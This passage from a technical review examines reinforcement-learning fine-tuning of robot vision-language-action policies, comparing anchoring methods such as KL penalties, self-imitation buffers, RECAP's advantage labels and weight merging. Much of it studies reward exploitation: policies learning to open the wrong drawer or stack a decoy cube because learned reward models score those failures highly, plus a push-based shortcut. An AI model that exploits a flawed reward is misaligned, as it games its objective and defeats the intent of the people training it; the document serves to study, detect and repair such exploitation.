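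The fine-tuned policy's trajectories also covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles, while the supervised policy stayed close to the paths of the motion planner that had produced its training data. When the simulator moved the object mid-episode, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 29% for a policy trained on 16,000 demonstrations. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the figures were 80% and 34%. A tight anchor to the demonstrated paths could have prevented some of that improvement.

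The reward in these experiments specified the correct object. When the table held two unfamiliar objects and the instruction named one, RL raised success from 30% to 58%. This task resembles the drawer problem, but the simulator recorded which object the gripper held, so it ruled out the confusion that a visual reward model can introduce.

Liu and colleagues also tried a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does compare the policy with a fixed reference. It learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories, scoring each trajectory by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the reference. DPO did worse than PPO, but this is weak evidence against anchoring because DPO learned from a fixed dataset while PPO kept collecting new trajectories. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the sparse reward made it hard to tell good trajectories from bad ones.

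### Imitating demonstrations and the policy's own successes

Wang and colleagues minimise

L = w(t) L_PPO + L_BC,

where L_BC is the behaviour-cloning loss on a buffer of stored trajectories. The weight w(t) is tanh(t/40,000), so it starts at zero, reaches 0.76 after 40,000 training steps and then approaches 1. Training is therefore pure imitation at first, while the critic is unreliable. The imitation loss keeps its full weight throughout the 500,000 steps.

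The buffer starts with ten demonstrations per task. Whenever the robot succeeds at least as fast as the slowest of those demonstrations, the trajectory is added to the buffer and the policy begins to imitate it too. Wang and colleagues call this self-behaviour cloning. They tested it with Octo-small, a compact VLA, on ten simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table shows results for five tasks and the average over all ten.

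| Success rate | Supervised, 10 demonstrations | Supervised, 100 demonstrations | Plain PPO | PPO with self-behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 29% | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Pushing | 34% | 96% | 0% | 77% |
| Opening a drawer | 92% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Closing a drawer | 100% | 100% | 47% | 98% |
| Closing a window | 100% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Average of ten tasks | 70% | 89% | 24% | 93% |

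Plain PPO scored zero on five of the ten tasks. Wang and colleagues interpret this as collapse and credit the imitation loss with preventing it. But the plain PPO runs used no additional demonstrations, while the runs with the imitation loss had ten per task in the buffer. PPO may have scored zero on some tasks because it never learned them, not because it lost a skill. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of the demonstrations and the imitation loss.

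In their tests on the pushing task, RL barely improved on supervised training when the buffer contained only the original demonstrations. When the buffer admitted every trajectory the robot generated, the final success rate was about 10% lower than with the speed limit. So PPO needed good trajectories to imitate, but anchoring it to a fixed set of ten demonstrations limited its improvement.

As the buffer grows, it anchors the policy less to the base. The speed rule also favours shortcuts. In the drawer-closing task, the supervised policy first located the handle, while the fine-tuned policy went straight to the drawer and pushed it shut. A typical fast attempt took 18 steps instead of 78. The designers presumably wanted this shortcut, but an unwanted one would enter the buffer just as easily if the reward counted it as a success.

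FORCE has a similar buffer and adds a critic. Zhang and colleagues train in three stages:

1. The policy and critic learn from demonstrations alone. The policy's loss rewards actions that the critic values and penalises disagreement with the demonstrator.
2. The robot collects a small batch of its own attempts, and the critic learns from these and the demonstrations together. This prepares it for the situations the policy will actually reach.
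3. The robot practises without human help. Half of each training batch comes from an expert buffer of demonstrations and successful attempts, and half from all the attempts so far.

In the third stage, half of the batch comes from the expert buffer, and the policy imitates all of it. For each situation in the other half, the policy proposes several actions. If the critic's value estimate, Q, is higher on average for these actions than for the stored action, the policy imitates the better ones, weighted by exp(Q/τ), where τ is a constant. Otherwise it imitates the stored action.

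Zhang and colleagues derive those weights from an objective with a KL penalty on distance from the current policy. The current policy changes at every update, so the penalty acts as a trust region. Only the expert buffer ties the policy to the demonstrations, and that buffer fills with the policy's own successes as training proceeds.

On a real arm, FORCE raised average success over six tasks from 48% after the first stage to 98%, and cut the average attempt from 115 steps to 39. Success at opening a drawer rose from 55% to 100%. In simulation, FORCE averaged 82% success with Octo, compared with 71% for ConRFT without human interventions. Without the second stage, performance dropped as soon as online training began. These tests don't isolate the effect of imitating the demonstrations.

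The critic's ratings determine how quickly the policy can move away from the stored data. Early in training, the critic usually rated stored actions above the policy's proposals. Later, on a cube-pushing task, most of the imitation targets were the policy's own actions. This is a sensible way to loosen the anchor if the critic is accurate, but, as with IBRL, a flawed reward would also loosen it for actions that exploit the flaw.

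### How RECAP labels good actions

RECAP avoids policy gradients altogether. Its model, π\*0.6, has a four-billion-parameter language backbone and a separate "action expert" of 860 million parameters, which generates arm movements by flow matching. Amin and colleagues needed a method that suits such a model and can learn from demonstrations, old attempts and human corrections alike. One round works as follows:

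1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A smaller network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps. The network outputs probabilities for 201 possible values instead of a single number.
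3. For each action, the system compares the value function's prediction at that moment with its prediction 50 steps, or one second, later. The difference, after subtracting the 50 steps, is the action's advantage.
4. The system labels actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The VLA trains by supervised learning on all the actions, with the label as part of its text input. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so that the model also learns to act without one.
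6. When the robot next performs the task, it always receives the positive label.

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 500 steps. If it predicts 430 more after the robot has taken 50 steps, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction and the advantage is +20. If it still predicts 500, the robot has made no progress in those 50 steps and the advantage is −50.

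The value function learns directly from the outcomes of past attempts, whether a person or a policy controlled the robot. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic estimating each action's value under the newest policy could be better in theory, but they found their version simple and highly reliable.

### Why conditioning on a label is a form of regularisation

Write π_ref for the mixture of behaviour in the training data, o for what the robot observes and I for the event that an action earns a positive label. By Bayes' rule,

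π_ref(a|o, I) = π_ref(a|o) × p(I|o, a) / p(I|o).

A model that learns to imitate the positively labelled actions therefore reproduces the reference policy, reweighted by each action's chance of a positive label. This has the same form as the exponential tilt, but that chance replaces the smooth factor exp(A/β) and is closer to a yes-or-no filter. If the network fits the data perfectly, an action that never occurs in the data still has probability zero.

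The resulting policy should also perform at least as well as the reference. In any situation, the reference policy's average advantage is zero by definition. Keeping only the actions with higher advantage can't lower that average, and a policy whose average advantage is never negative earns at least as much reward over an episode as the reference. Amin and colleagues take this guarantee from earlier work and use it to justify the method.

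The guarantee applies to the true advantage, averaged over random outcomes, but each label depends on the outcome of a single attempt. A stricter threshold can therefore make the policy worse when outcomes are random. In the earlier example, a gentle pull is worth 0.5, a hard pull has a 40% chance of earning 1, and a reference policy that does each half the time earns 0.45 on average. The observed advantage is 0.55 for a successful hard pull, −0.45 for a failed one, and 0.05 for a gentle pull. With a threshold of 0, the resulting policy pulls gently 71% of the time and earns 0.47 on average. With a threshold of 0.1, only successful hard pulls get the positive label, so the policy always pulls hard and earns 0.40.

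### How the threshold sets the distance

The share of positive actions determines how far RECAP can move from its reference policy. If a fraction f of the reference policy's actions in a situation are positive, the new policy makes those actions 1/f times as likely and never takes the rest. The KL divergence in that situation is ln(1/f).

During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions counted as positive. If that share were the same in every situation and luck did not affect the labels, this threshold would allow 0.92 nats per decision. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they labelled only about 10% positive, which would allow 2.3 nats. The policy trained on demonstrations already succeeded at that task but was slow, so the stricter threshold selected for speed.

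Neither setting gives meaningful protection against rare outcomes over a long episode. Over 100 decisions, even the looser filter of 40% allows 92 nats of divergence. Protection comes instead from the data's coverage, because the policy can only choose actions that a person or an earlier policy has taken.

Engineers can also sharpen the policy after training by raising the ratio π_ref(a|o, I)/π_ref(a|o) to a power above 1 before multiplying it by π_ref(a|o). The paper calls this power β, but increasing it moves the policy further from its reference, the opposite of increasing β in a KL penalty. Amin and colleagues used powers between 1.5 and 2.5 where that helped. They relied mainly on the threshold, because high powers produced aggressive movements and didn't affect the part of the model that outputs tokens.

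### A reference that moves, and a restart that doesn't

Because RECAP's reference policy changes as the robot's attempts join the training data, each round reweights a mixture that earlier rounds have already shifted.

Suppose the robot opens the wrong drawer in 14% of its first attempts, the choice depends on one decision, and the labels wrongly mark it as positive. If 40% of actions are labeled positive, the first round raises the rate to 35%. If the second round trains on equal amounts of old and new attempts, the mistake appears in 24.5% of the data, and the new policy repeats it 61% of the time. A third round raises the rate to 92%. With a fixed reference, the rate would stay at 35% after every later round. Including demonstrations in the mixture would slow the rise, since the demonstrator opened the right drawer.

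Each round restarts both the policy and the value function from their pretrained checkpoints. This stops errors in the weights, such as overfitting to one batch of attempts or damage to general visual skills, from building up over rounds. The policy's checkpoint was saved before the model trained on demonstrations of the target task, so each round has to learn the task again from the accumulated data.

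But a restarted model still learns any change in behaviour from the accumulated data. In the drawer calculation, restarting from the checkpoint would not change the rates, because the wrong-drawer attempts would still be in the training set with positive labels. Restarting can keep the network healthy without keeping its behaviour close to the base policy. Amin and colleagues restart to avoid drift, but their experiments don't compare this with continuing from the latest model.

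### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. RECAP doubled throughput on espresso and diverse laundry compared with an already strong model, which had trained with advantage labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then on demonstrations of the target task.

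Improvement wasn't always steady. On T-shirts and shorts, one round of 300 attempts without human corrections raised success above 90%, and a second round mainly increased speed. Throughput rose by half over the two rounds. On box assembly, each round added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting value after the second.

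The researchers also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates past actions with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage. Both barely improved on the starting model. PPO was stable only with a very tight trust region, and it learned little under that constraint. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. AWR gives most of the weight to a few good actions, while RECAP also trains on bad actions, which teach it what the negative label means.

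The comparison favours PPO and AWR in one respect, because they trained on data that RECAP's better policies had collected. It favours RECAP in others. PPO normally collects fresh attempts after every update, which was impractical on real robots, and it had to use an approximate probability for the flow-matching actions. PPO and AWR also started from π0.6, which lacked the earlier training with advantage labels. The result supports RECAP for learning from batches of real-robot data, but it doesn't show that PPO is a poor choice in a fast simulator, where Liu and colleagues used it successfully.

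In the test most relevant to reward exploitation, Amin and colleagues checked whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, but the shirt was laid out in a way that often led the starting policy to finish with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

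So staying near past behaviour need not preserve a common mistake. The starting policy sometimes folded the shirt correctly, and RECAP could make those successes more frequent. Abandoning a common behaviour takes little divergence, as expected from the KL arithmetic. But the correction depended on people recognising the mistake and labelling those attempts as failures. If they had ignored the collar when labelling, RECAP would not have favoured either fold.

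### Losing other skills

None of these recipes directly protects skills outside the task being trained. This matters less in RECAP because Amin and colleagues train a separate specialist for each task and keep the pretrained model. But a household robot that must fold towels after learning to open a drawer would need a single model that retains both skills.

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, measured the loss directly, although they fine-tuned on demonstrations rather than with RL. They fine-tuned a π0 model, already trained on 117 simulated tasks, on one new task at a time, with about 45 demonstrations each. As training continued, the model got better at the new task and worse at the old ones. After too many steps, even its performance on the new task fell. Small changes to the scene, such as a new background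 or extra objects, also reduced success considerably.

Their remedy, RETAIN, averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pre + α θ_ft.

Here θ_pre and θ_ft are the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. This is the same as adding a fraction α of the change from fine-tuning to the pretrained weights. Merging takes no extra training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

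Yadav and colleagues tested RETAIN on a real robot arm that learned to wipe a whiteboard and put plates in a rack. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70% to 80% success in the setting where they had recorded the demonstrations, but averaged 30% to 50% in scenes with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions. In those scenes, the merged models reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard task and over 60% on the plate task. On 44 other tasks, they did about as well as the pretrained model.

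Two other ways to limit weight changes, LoRA and freezing the language backbone while training the rest, worked less well than merging in new scenes. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data helped preserve old skills. It worked best when combined with merging, which also seems to carry the pretrained model's ability to handle unfamiliar scenes over to the new task.

The choice of weights to merge affects the result. In simulation, averaging only the language backbone worked about as well as averaging the whole model. On one task studied in detail, the best combination kept 80% of the change to the backbone and all of the change to the vision encoder and action expert. Yadav and colleagues don't fully understand why merging works. More pretraining data made merging more effective in new scenes, which suggests that the merged model can recover only abilities the pretrained model had.

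For RL, merging would be easier to tune than a KL penalty, because an engineer can try several values of α on a finished policy, while changing β means repeating the training. Each value of α still needs testing on the robot. If α is too small, the merged weights stay too close to the pretrained ones and the policy loses the new skill. In the simulated tests, success fell to nearly zero when this happened.

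Merging also does not limit how much the robot's behaviour can change. Halving the change in the weights need not halve the change in how often the robot opens the wrong drawer, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. When Yadav and colleagues taught the two skills in sequence, they merged each one into the result of the previous merge, so the model they were preserving also changed. This method kept the first skill better than sequential fine-tuning on mixed data did, but it could also preserve any mistakes the robot learned with that skill.

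## Does anchoring stop a robot policy from exploiting a learned reward?

An anchor gives little protection when the base policy already makes the mistake that a reward model overrates. The most direct evidence comes from the drawer task in *CRITICHACK*, where the base policy does make such a mistake. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one diffusion policy against learned rewards and against the simulator's own record of the task, then measured how far each resulting policy had moved from the base. They did not compare anchors of different strengths, so the likely effect of a tighter anchor has to be calculated.

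### The drawer experiment

The base policy learned from demonstrations alone. Each episode lasted 300 simulator steps, during which the policy made 75 decisions. The researchers trained all 252 million parameters of the denoiser with PPO, in 40 rounds of 126 episodes. They adjusted the learning rate to keep each updated policy close to the previous one (a trust region), but the objective had no term to keep the policy close to the base policy.

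After each episode, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Other runs used RoboReward-8B, a reward model that rates an execution's progress from 1 to 5 (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, *RoboReward*, 2026). In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer actually opened, as a fraction of the required 54 mm. An execution counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

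The base policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

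Every Robometer run raised both outcomes. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

The published recipe deducts a point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On executions from a related experiment, the probability exceeded that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. The recipe would therefore end the episode, and with it the per-step penalty, more often when the robot had opened the wrong drawer than when it had succeeded.

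Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that had achieved nothing. Luo and colleagues tracked individual test executions in a second study that began from a policy earlier training had exposed to both reward models. After training against Robometer, 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures.

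The effect carried over to a physical arm. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies, with no further training, on a real cabinet built to match the simulated one, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the base policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% for the control policies, which were trained on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer training and 20.0% with true completion. The interval for the gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and control policies is wide, from 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

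### How an accurate reward model can miss the mistake

On the base policy's executions, Robometer barely distinguished successes from wrong-object failures, but a common test run before training would have given little cause for concern. The test measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The success scored higher 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-object failure, where chance would give 50%.

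This weakness is hard to see in the overall figure because only 72 of the 424 failures (17%) were wrong-object failures. Robometer ranked successes above those failures 54% of the time and above the other failures 91% of the time, so the weighted average is 0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% = 85%.

Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02 for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those of it opening the upper one averaged 0.60. Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it does not reliably connect the instruction to a particular drawer. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one made the ranking worse.

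Both reward-model teams had tried to prevent such errors. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Liang and colleagues took those instructions from different tasks, so probably few of the videos show the instructed action on a neighbouring object. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues went further and relabelled successful videos with instructions that narrowly fail to match them. Yet in the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

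According to Luo and colleagues, the Robometer paper had already reported that RoboReward produces false positives by giving high scores to wrong-object executions, and that these scores reinforce incorrect behaviour during online RL. Robometer turned out to have a similar weakness, which its good overall accuracy concealed. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples that show the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

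More accurate reward models tend to produce more successful policies. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the policy's performance after RL. The drawer result fits this finding, since success rose there too. But average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a rare type of failure will become more common.

### Which outcomes grow

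Under the exponential tilt, an outcome should become more common at first if it scores higher than the executions it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other execution, so its score should be compared with the overall average. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, successes 0.64 and all executions 0.32. Both outcomes should therefore become more common at first, even though successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures.

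It also suggests that a more capable base policy would be less vulnerable. Suppose the average score for each outcome stayed the same, but the base policy succeeded in 90% of executions, opened the wrong drawer in 7% and failed in other ways in 3%. The overall average would be about 0.62. Executions that opened the wrong drawer would then score just below average, so weak optimisation would make them rarer.

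Luo and colleagues tested the rule in advance on a second task, in which the arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stands next to the target. The arm stacked the target in half of the demonstrations used to train the base policy and the decoy in the other half, and the trained policy mostly chose a cube by position instead of colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the target, and the comparison is between those two outcomes.

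Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would increase decoy stacks. They rose from 20% to 69% of executions, while training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, the same reasoning predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

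The third test kept the target in the first position but trained with both near-red and blue decoys. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target fairly well. The policy chose one position for both decoys, so under the rule, training on the blue cases should also shift its choice towards the target in the near-red cases. Decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

In the swapped placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all executions averaged 0.34, so comparing decoy stacks with the overall average would have led to an incorrect prediction of growth. The correct prediction required knowing that the policy was trading one cube for the other.

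The rule is less reliable for the size of a change than for its direction. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the base policy's drawer executions to match the reward gained in training, wrong-object failures rose by 7.2 points. The measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how often the base policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas fine-tuning all the denoiser's weights also creates new ones.

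### Distance from the base did not separate good training from bad

The policies that exploited Robometer ended up hardly any further from the base policy than the control policies did, which is evidence against the idea that reward exploitation comes from moving too far from the base policy. The table gives the KL divergence of the denoising chain at each decision, with outcome changes in percentage points. The first two rows pool eight runs each, so their changes differ slightly from the five-run figures above. The warm start is the policy from the second study, which had already been trained against the two reward models.

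| Starting policy and reward | Rounds | KL per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, Robometer | 40 | 2.46 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Base policy, true completion | 40 | 2.33 | +14.5 | +1.9 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
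| Warm start, Robometer × outcome classifier | 40 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The policies in the last row were trained on Robometer's score multiplied by the output of a small classifier, which Luo and colleagues had trained on 384 executions labelled by the simulator. These policies moved further from the base policy than the ones trained on Robometer alone, so a limit on that distance would have restricted them more. Yet their success rate rose by nearly twice as much, with no increase in wrong-object failures.

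In the warm-start runs on Robometer, wrong-object failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint. A tighter anchor would therefore probably have reduced them, but success also increased with distance. After ten rounds, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points. After forty rounds, failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. The ten-round changes are small and uncertain, but they give no sign that staying closer to the starting policy leads to fewer wrong-object failures per point of success gained.

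Calculating the effect of the tilt leads to the same expectation. When the tilt is weak, each outcome's rate rises by roughly its base rate times how far its score is above the average, divided by β. Before dividing by β, this product is 0.172 × 0.32 = 0.055 for successes and 0.141 × 0.29 = 0.041 for wrong-object failures. Each added point of success therefore brings about three-quarters of a point of wrong-object failures, whatever the value of β. Setting β = 4 would limit the rise in wrong-object failures to about one point, but it would also limit the rise in success to 1.4 points.

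A hard limit on KL would work no better. The Robometer policies moved 2.46 nats per decision, or about 185 nats over an episode's 75 decisions. The change in their outcome rates required at least 0.09 nats, roughly a two-thousandth of that total. Most of the measured distance probably reflects changes in how the arm moves, or in how the denoising chain arrives at the same action. The control policies' better outcomes required at least 0.07 nats, so a limit loose enough to allow that improvement could also allow most of the exploitation.

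In the stacking task, raising the rate of decoy stacks (the exploit) from 20% to 69% takes a trajectory KL of at least 0.55 nats, while raising correct stacks from 19% to 82%, which the researchers later achieved with a better reward, takes at least 0.93 nats. Any single limit on trajectory KL loose enough to allow that improvement in correct stacks would therefore also allow the exploit.

### A KL penalty on a frozen denoiser

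One set of experiments in *CRITICHACK* did include an anchor. In these noise-steering experiments, a selector picked one of the 24 noise sequences at the start of each episode, initially with equal probability. *CRITICHACK* trained some selectors with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each execution with others in its group instead of using a critic. For these selectors, it added a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, for moving away from the uniform choice.

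Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in 64 test executions, and successes fell from 12 to 4. In a repeat with a different random seed, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. When the reward was true completion and the penalty stayed the same, the two selectors reached 54 and 58 successes, with one wrong-object failure between them. So the frozen network could reliably open the correct drawer, but Robometer's scores led the selector to choose noise that opened the other one.

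The penalty was weak, though. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so a score one standard deviation above average counts as 1. The KL divergence from a uniform choice among 24 options can't exceed ln 24, or 3.2 nats. Multiplied by 0.04, this limits the penalty to 0.13, which is small compared with the differences in reward. Selectors trained with PPO instead had a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform choice. Their wrong-object failures also rose, from 4 to 28 out of 32 in one run.

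A tighter penalty should have reduced the damage. Going from 8 to 54 failures in 64 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.3 nats, so a limit below that would have prevented a change of this size. It could still have allowed the failure rate to double, which can happen with less than 0.1 nats.

The fall in success also shows that stronger optimisation can replace successes with wrong-object failures. These selectors used the warm start's denoiser, whose wrong-object failures scored higher on average than its successes, 0.70 against 0.63. In the warm-start study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions were wrong-object failures. Mild optimisation can replace the many attempts that achieve nothing with a mixture of successes and wrong-object failures, but once a policy concentrates on the highest scores, wrong-object failures displace successes too. An anchor that stopped training before that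 stage might have preserved the successes, but wrong-object failures would probably still have increased.

Luo and colleagues tested selectors on both tasks with two rewards, Robometer and LIV, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. Exploitation appeared as a clear increase in wrong-object failures in 11 of the 29 settings they evaluated, including all five drawer runs with Robometer and none of the six with LIV. Where they could apply the tilt, its predictions ranked the settings in nearly the same order as the measured changes did (rank correlation 0.89).

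The paper is a preprint that tests two tasks, using task-specific diffusion policies instead of a large VLA, and it does not sweep β. The most needed experiment would apply full fine-tuning to the drawer task, with Robometer as the reward and a KL penalty towards the base policy at several strengths, and would measure success and wrong-object failures separately. That would test whether some value of β gives a better trade-off than the tilt implies.

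### Where a KL penalty did preserve performance

A KL penalty can preserve behavior that the base policy performs reliably but the reward leaves out. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned diffusion policies to satisfy human preferences. In its Push-T task, a round pusher slides a T-shaped block onto a target, and the new preference was for the pusher to stay out of one corner of the table. A reward model learned this preference from a person's comparisons of 1,024 pairs of states. The reward depended on the pusher's position and gave no credit for moving the block to the target.

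Their anchor is a penalty on the KL divergence of the denoising chain. The policy barely changed when this penalty had a large weight, but with a small weight it followed the preference and became much worse at pushing the block. In the main results, success fell only from 98% to 90%, while the average episode grew from 58 to 120 steps because the pusher had to take a longer route.

The anchor works better here because the base policy rarely fails. Reducing success from 98% to 50% takes at least 1.3 nats of trajectory KL, about 35 times the 0.04 nats needed to raise wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 24%.

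The reward in Push-T also correctly expressed the preference about the corner, but it left out a skill that the policy then lost. Chen and colleagues found a less regular pattern in two stacking tasks, where preferences for better-centred or better-aligned cubes helped with the original task. Success rose from 88% to 92% and 96%. The experiments therefore support using a KL penalty against forgetting, but they don't test it against a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong behaviour.

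A KL test on a navigation task needs similarly careful interpretation. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to move through simulated rooms until its camera view matched a target picture. One version succeeded in 24.8% of episodes after supervised training. After GRPO with a KL penalty towards that version, success fell to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01.

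The tighter anchor limited the damage, but the supervised policy still outperformed both fine-tuned policies. Every run included a penalty, so the tests can't show how much worse an unanchored policy would have performed.

The reward in this case was a fixed rule, not a learned model. It gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and 1 if the answer also chose the expert's action. The policy was trained on isolated moments from the expert's routes. At β = 0.01, it matched the expert's action in 72% of such moments but reached the target view in only 9.4% of full episodes. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors, which the agent never learned to recover from.

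The KL penalty also covered only the expert's positions, so it didn't hold the policy to its earlier behaviour anywhere else. When the researchers instead rewarded progress over complete episodes, again with β = 0.01, success rose slightly from 50.8% to 51.4%. That run differed in other ways too, including a better starting policy and a learning rate ten times lower, so the gain can't be attributed to the change of reward alone.

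### Checking and repairing the reward

The rule about competing outcomes gives engineers a way to examine a reward before training:

1. Run the base policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all of them with the proposed reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they can replace.

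If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 executions for this check, while a single training run used 5,040. The check was correct in all nine of their studies with full fine-tuning, and they made seven of the predictions before training. On a real robot, a person can label the videos by hand. In the base policy's hardware trials, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have predicted more of these failures there too.

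Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the failure first. In the drawer task, the researchers gave the upper drawer its own label because they were looking for it. An exploit nobody has named would be counted under "other failures", and one the base policy never produced in the test episodes would have no score to compare.

To remove the flaw itself, Luo and colleagues changed the images that Robometer receives. After each execution, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames and move every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position. They then re-render the frames, and Robometer scores them with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, with the middle one still closed. This requires no labels and no further training of the reward model.

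Wrong-object failures in the drawer task then scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, and both groups succeeded about equally often.

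In one control, rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back still produced the exploit on both tasks, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Another control set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. In the drawer task, this reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 executions, because 85 of the base policy's 88 successes also moved another drawer that far.

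The repair depends on a simulator that can put objects back. The physical robot only ran policies already trained in simulation, so the experiment does not show how to repair a reward during practice on hardware. Re-rendering can also hide damage. If the robot knocked over a glass while reaching for the handle, the new images would show the glass upright, and the reward would be the same as for a careful attempt. A tight anchor might still help prevent such damage if the base policy seldom caused it.

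## What can be exploited when the reward is a plain success signal or a simulator?

When success is read from a simulator's record of the task, one drawer can't be mistaken for another, but a robot can still succeed in ways that no demonstrator showed and perhaps nobody wanted. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe a case that could count as progress or failure. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. One task is to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. The reward was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise.

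After RL, the policy pushed the can to the pot without picking it up. The researchers saw the same change in tasks of placing one object to the left or right of another, and named it "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut. They present it as a more efficient solution and as evidence that RL can discover strategies absent from the demonstrations. They attribute it to the simple reward, which gives a push and a grasp the same score as long as the can ends up in the right place.

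Equal rewards for successful pushes and grasps explain why training allowed pushing, but not why pushing replaced grasping. The exponential tilt does not change the ratio between two equally rewarded outcomes, so pushing probably succeeded more often per attempt. Before RL, the policy completed the can task in 28% of attempts. If, for example, grasps succeeded 28% of the time and pushes 60%, pushes would receive more reward than the average attempt and become more common. The training objective also averages over the actions in each attempt, which gives each action in a short success more weight. This may favour quick methods even though the reward has no bonus for speed.

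The policy was also unusually free to find the shortcut because training used no KL penalty. In the conference version of the paper, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain that removing the penalty saves memory and time, and that keeping it could limit exploration of new behaviours. They also made the policy's choices more random during practice by raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6. If two options have probabilities of 99% and 1%, this change raises the rarer one to about 5%.

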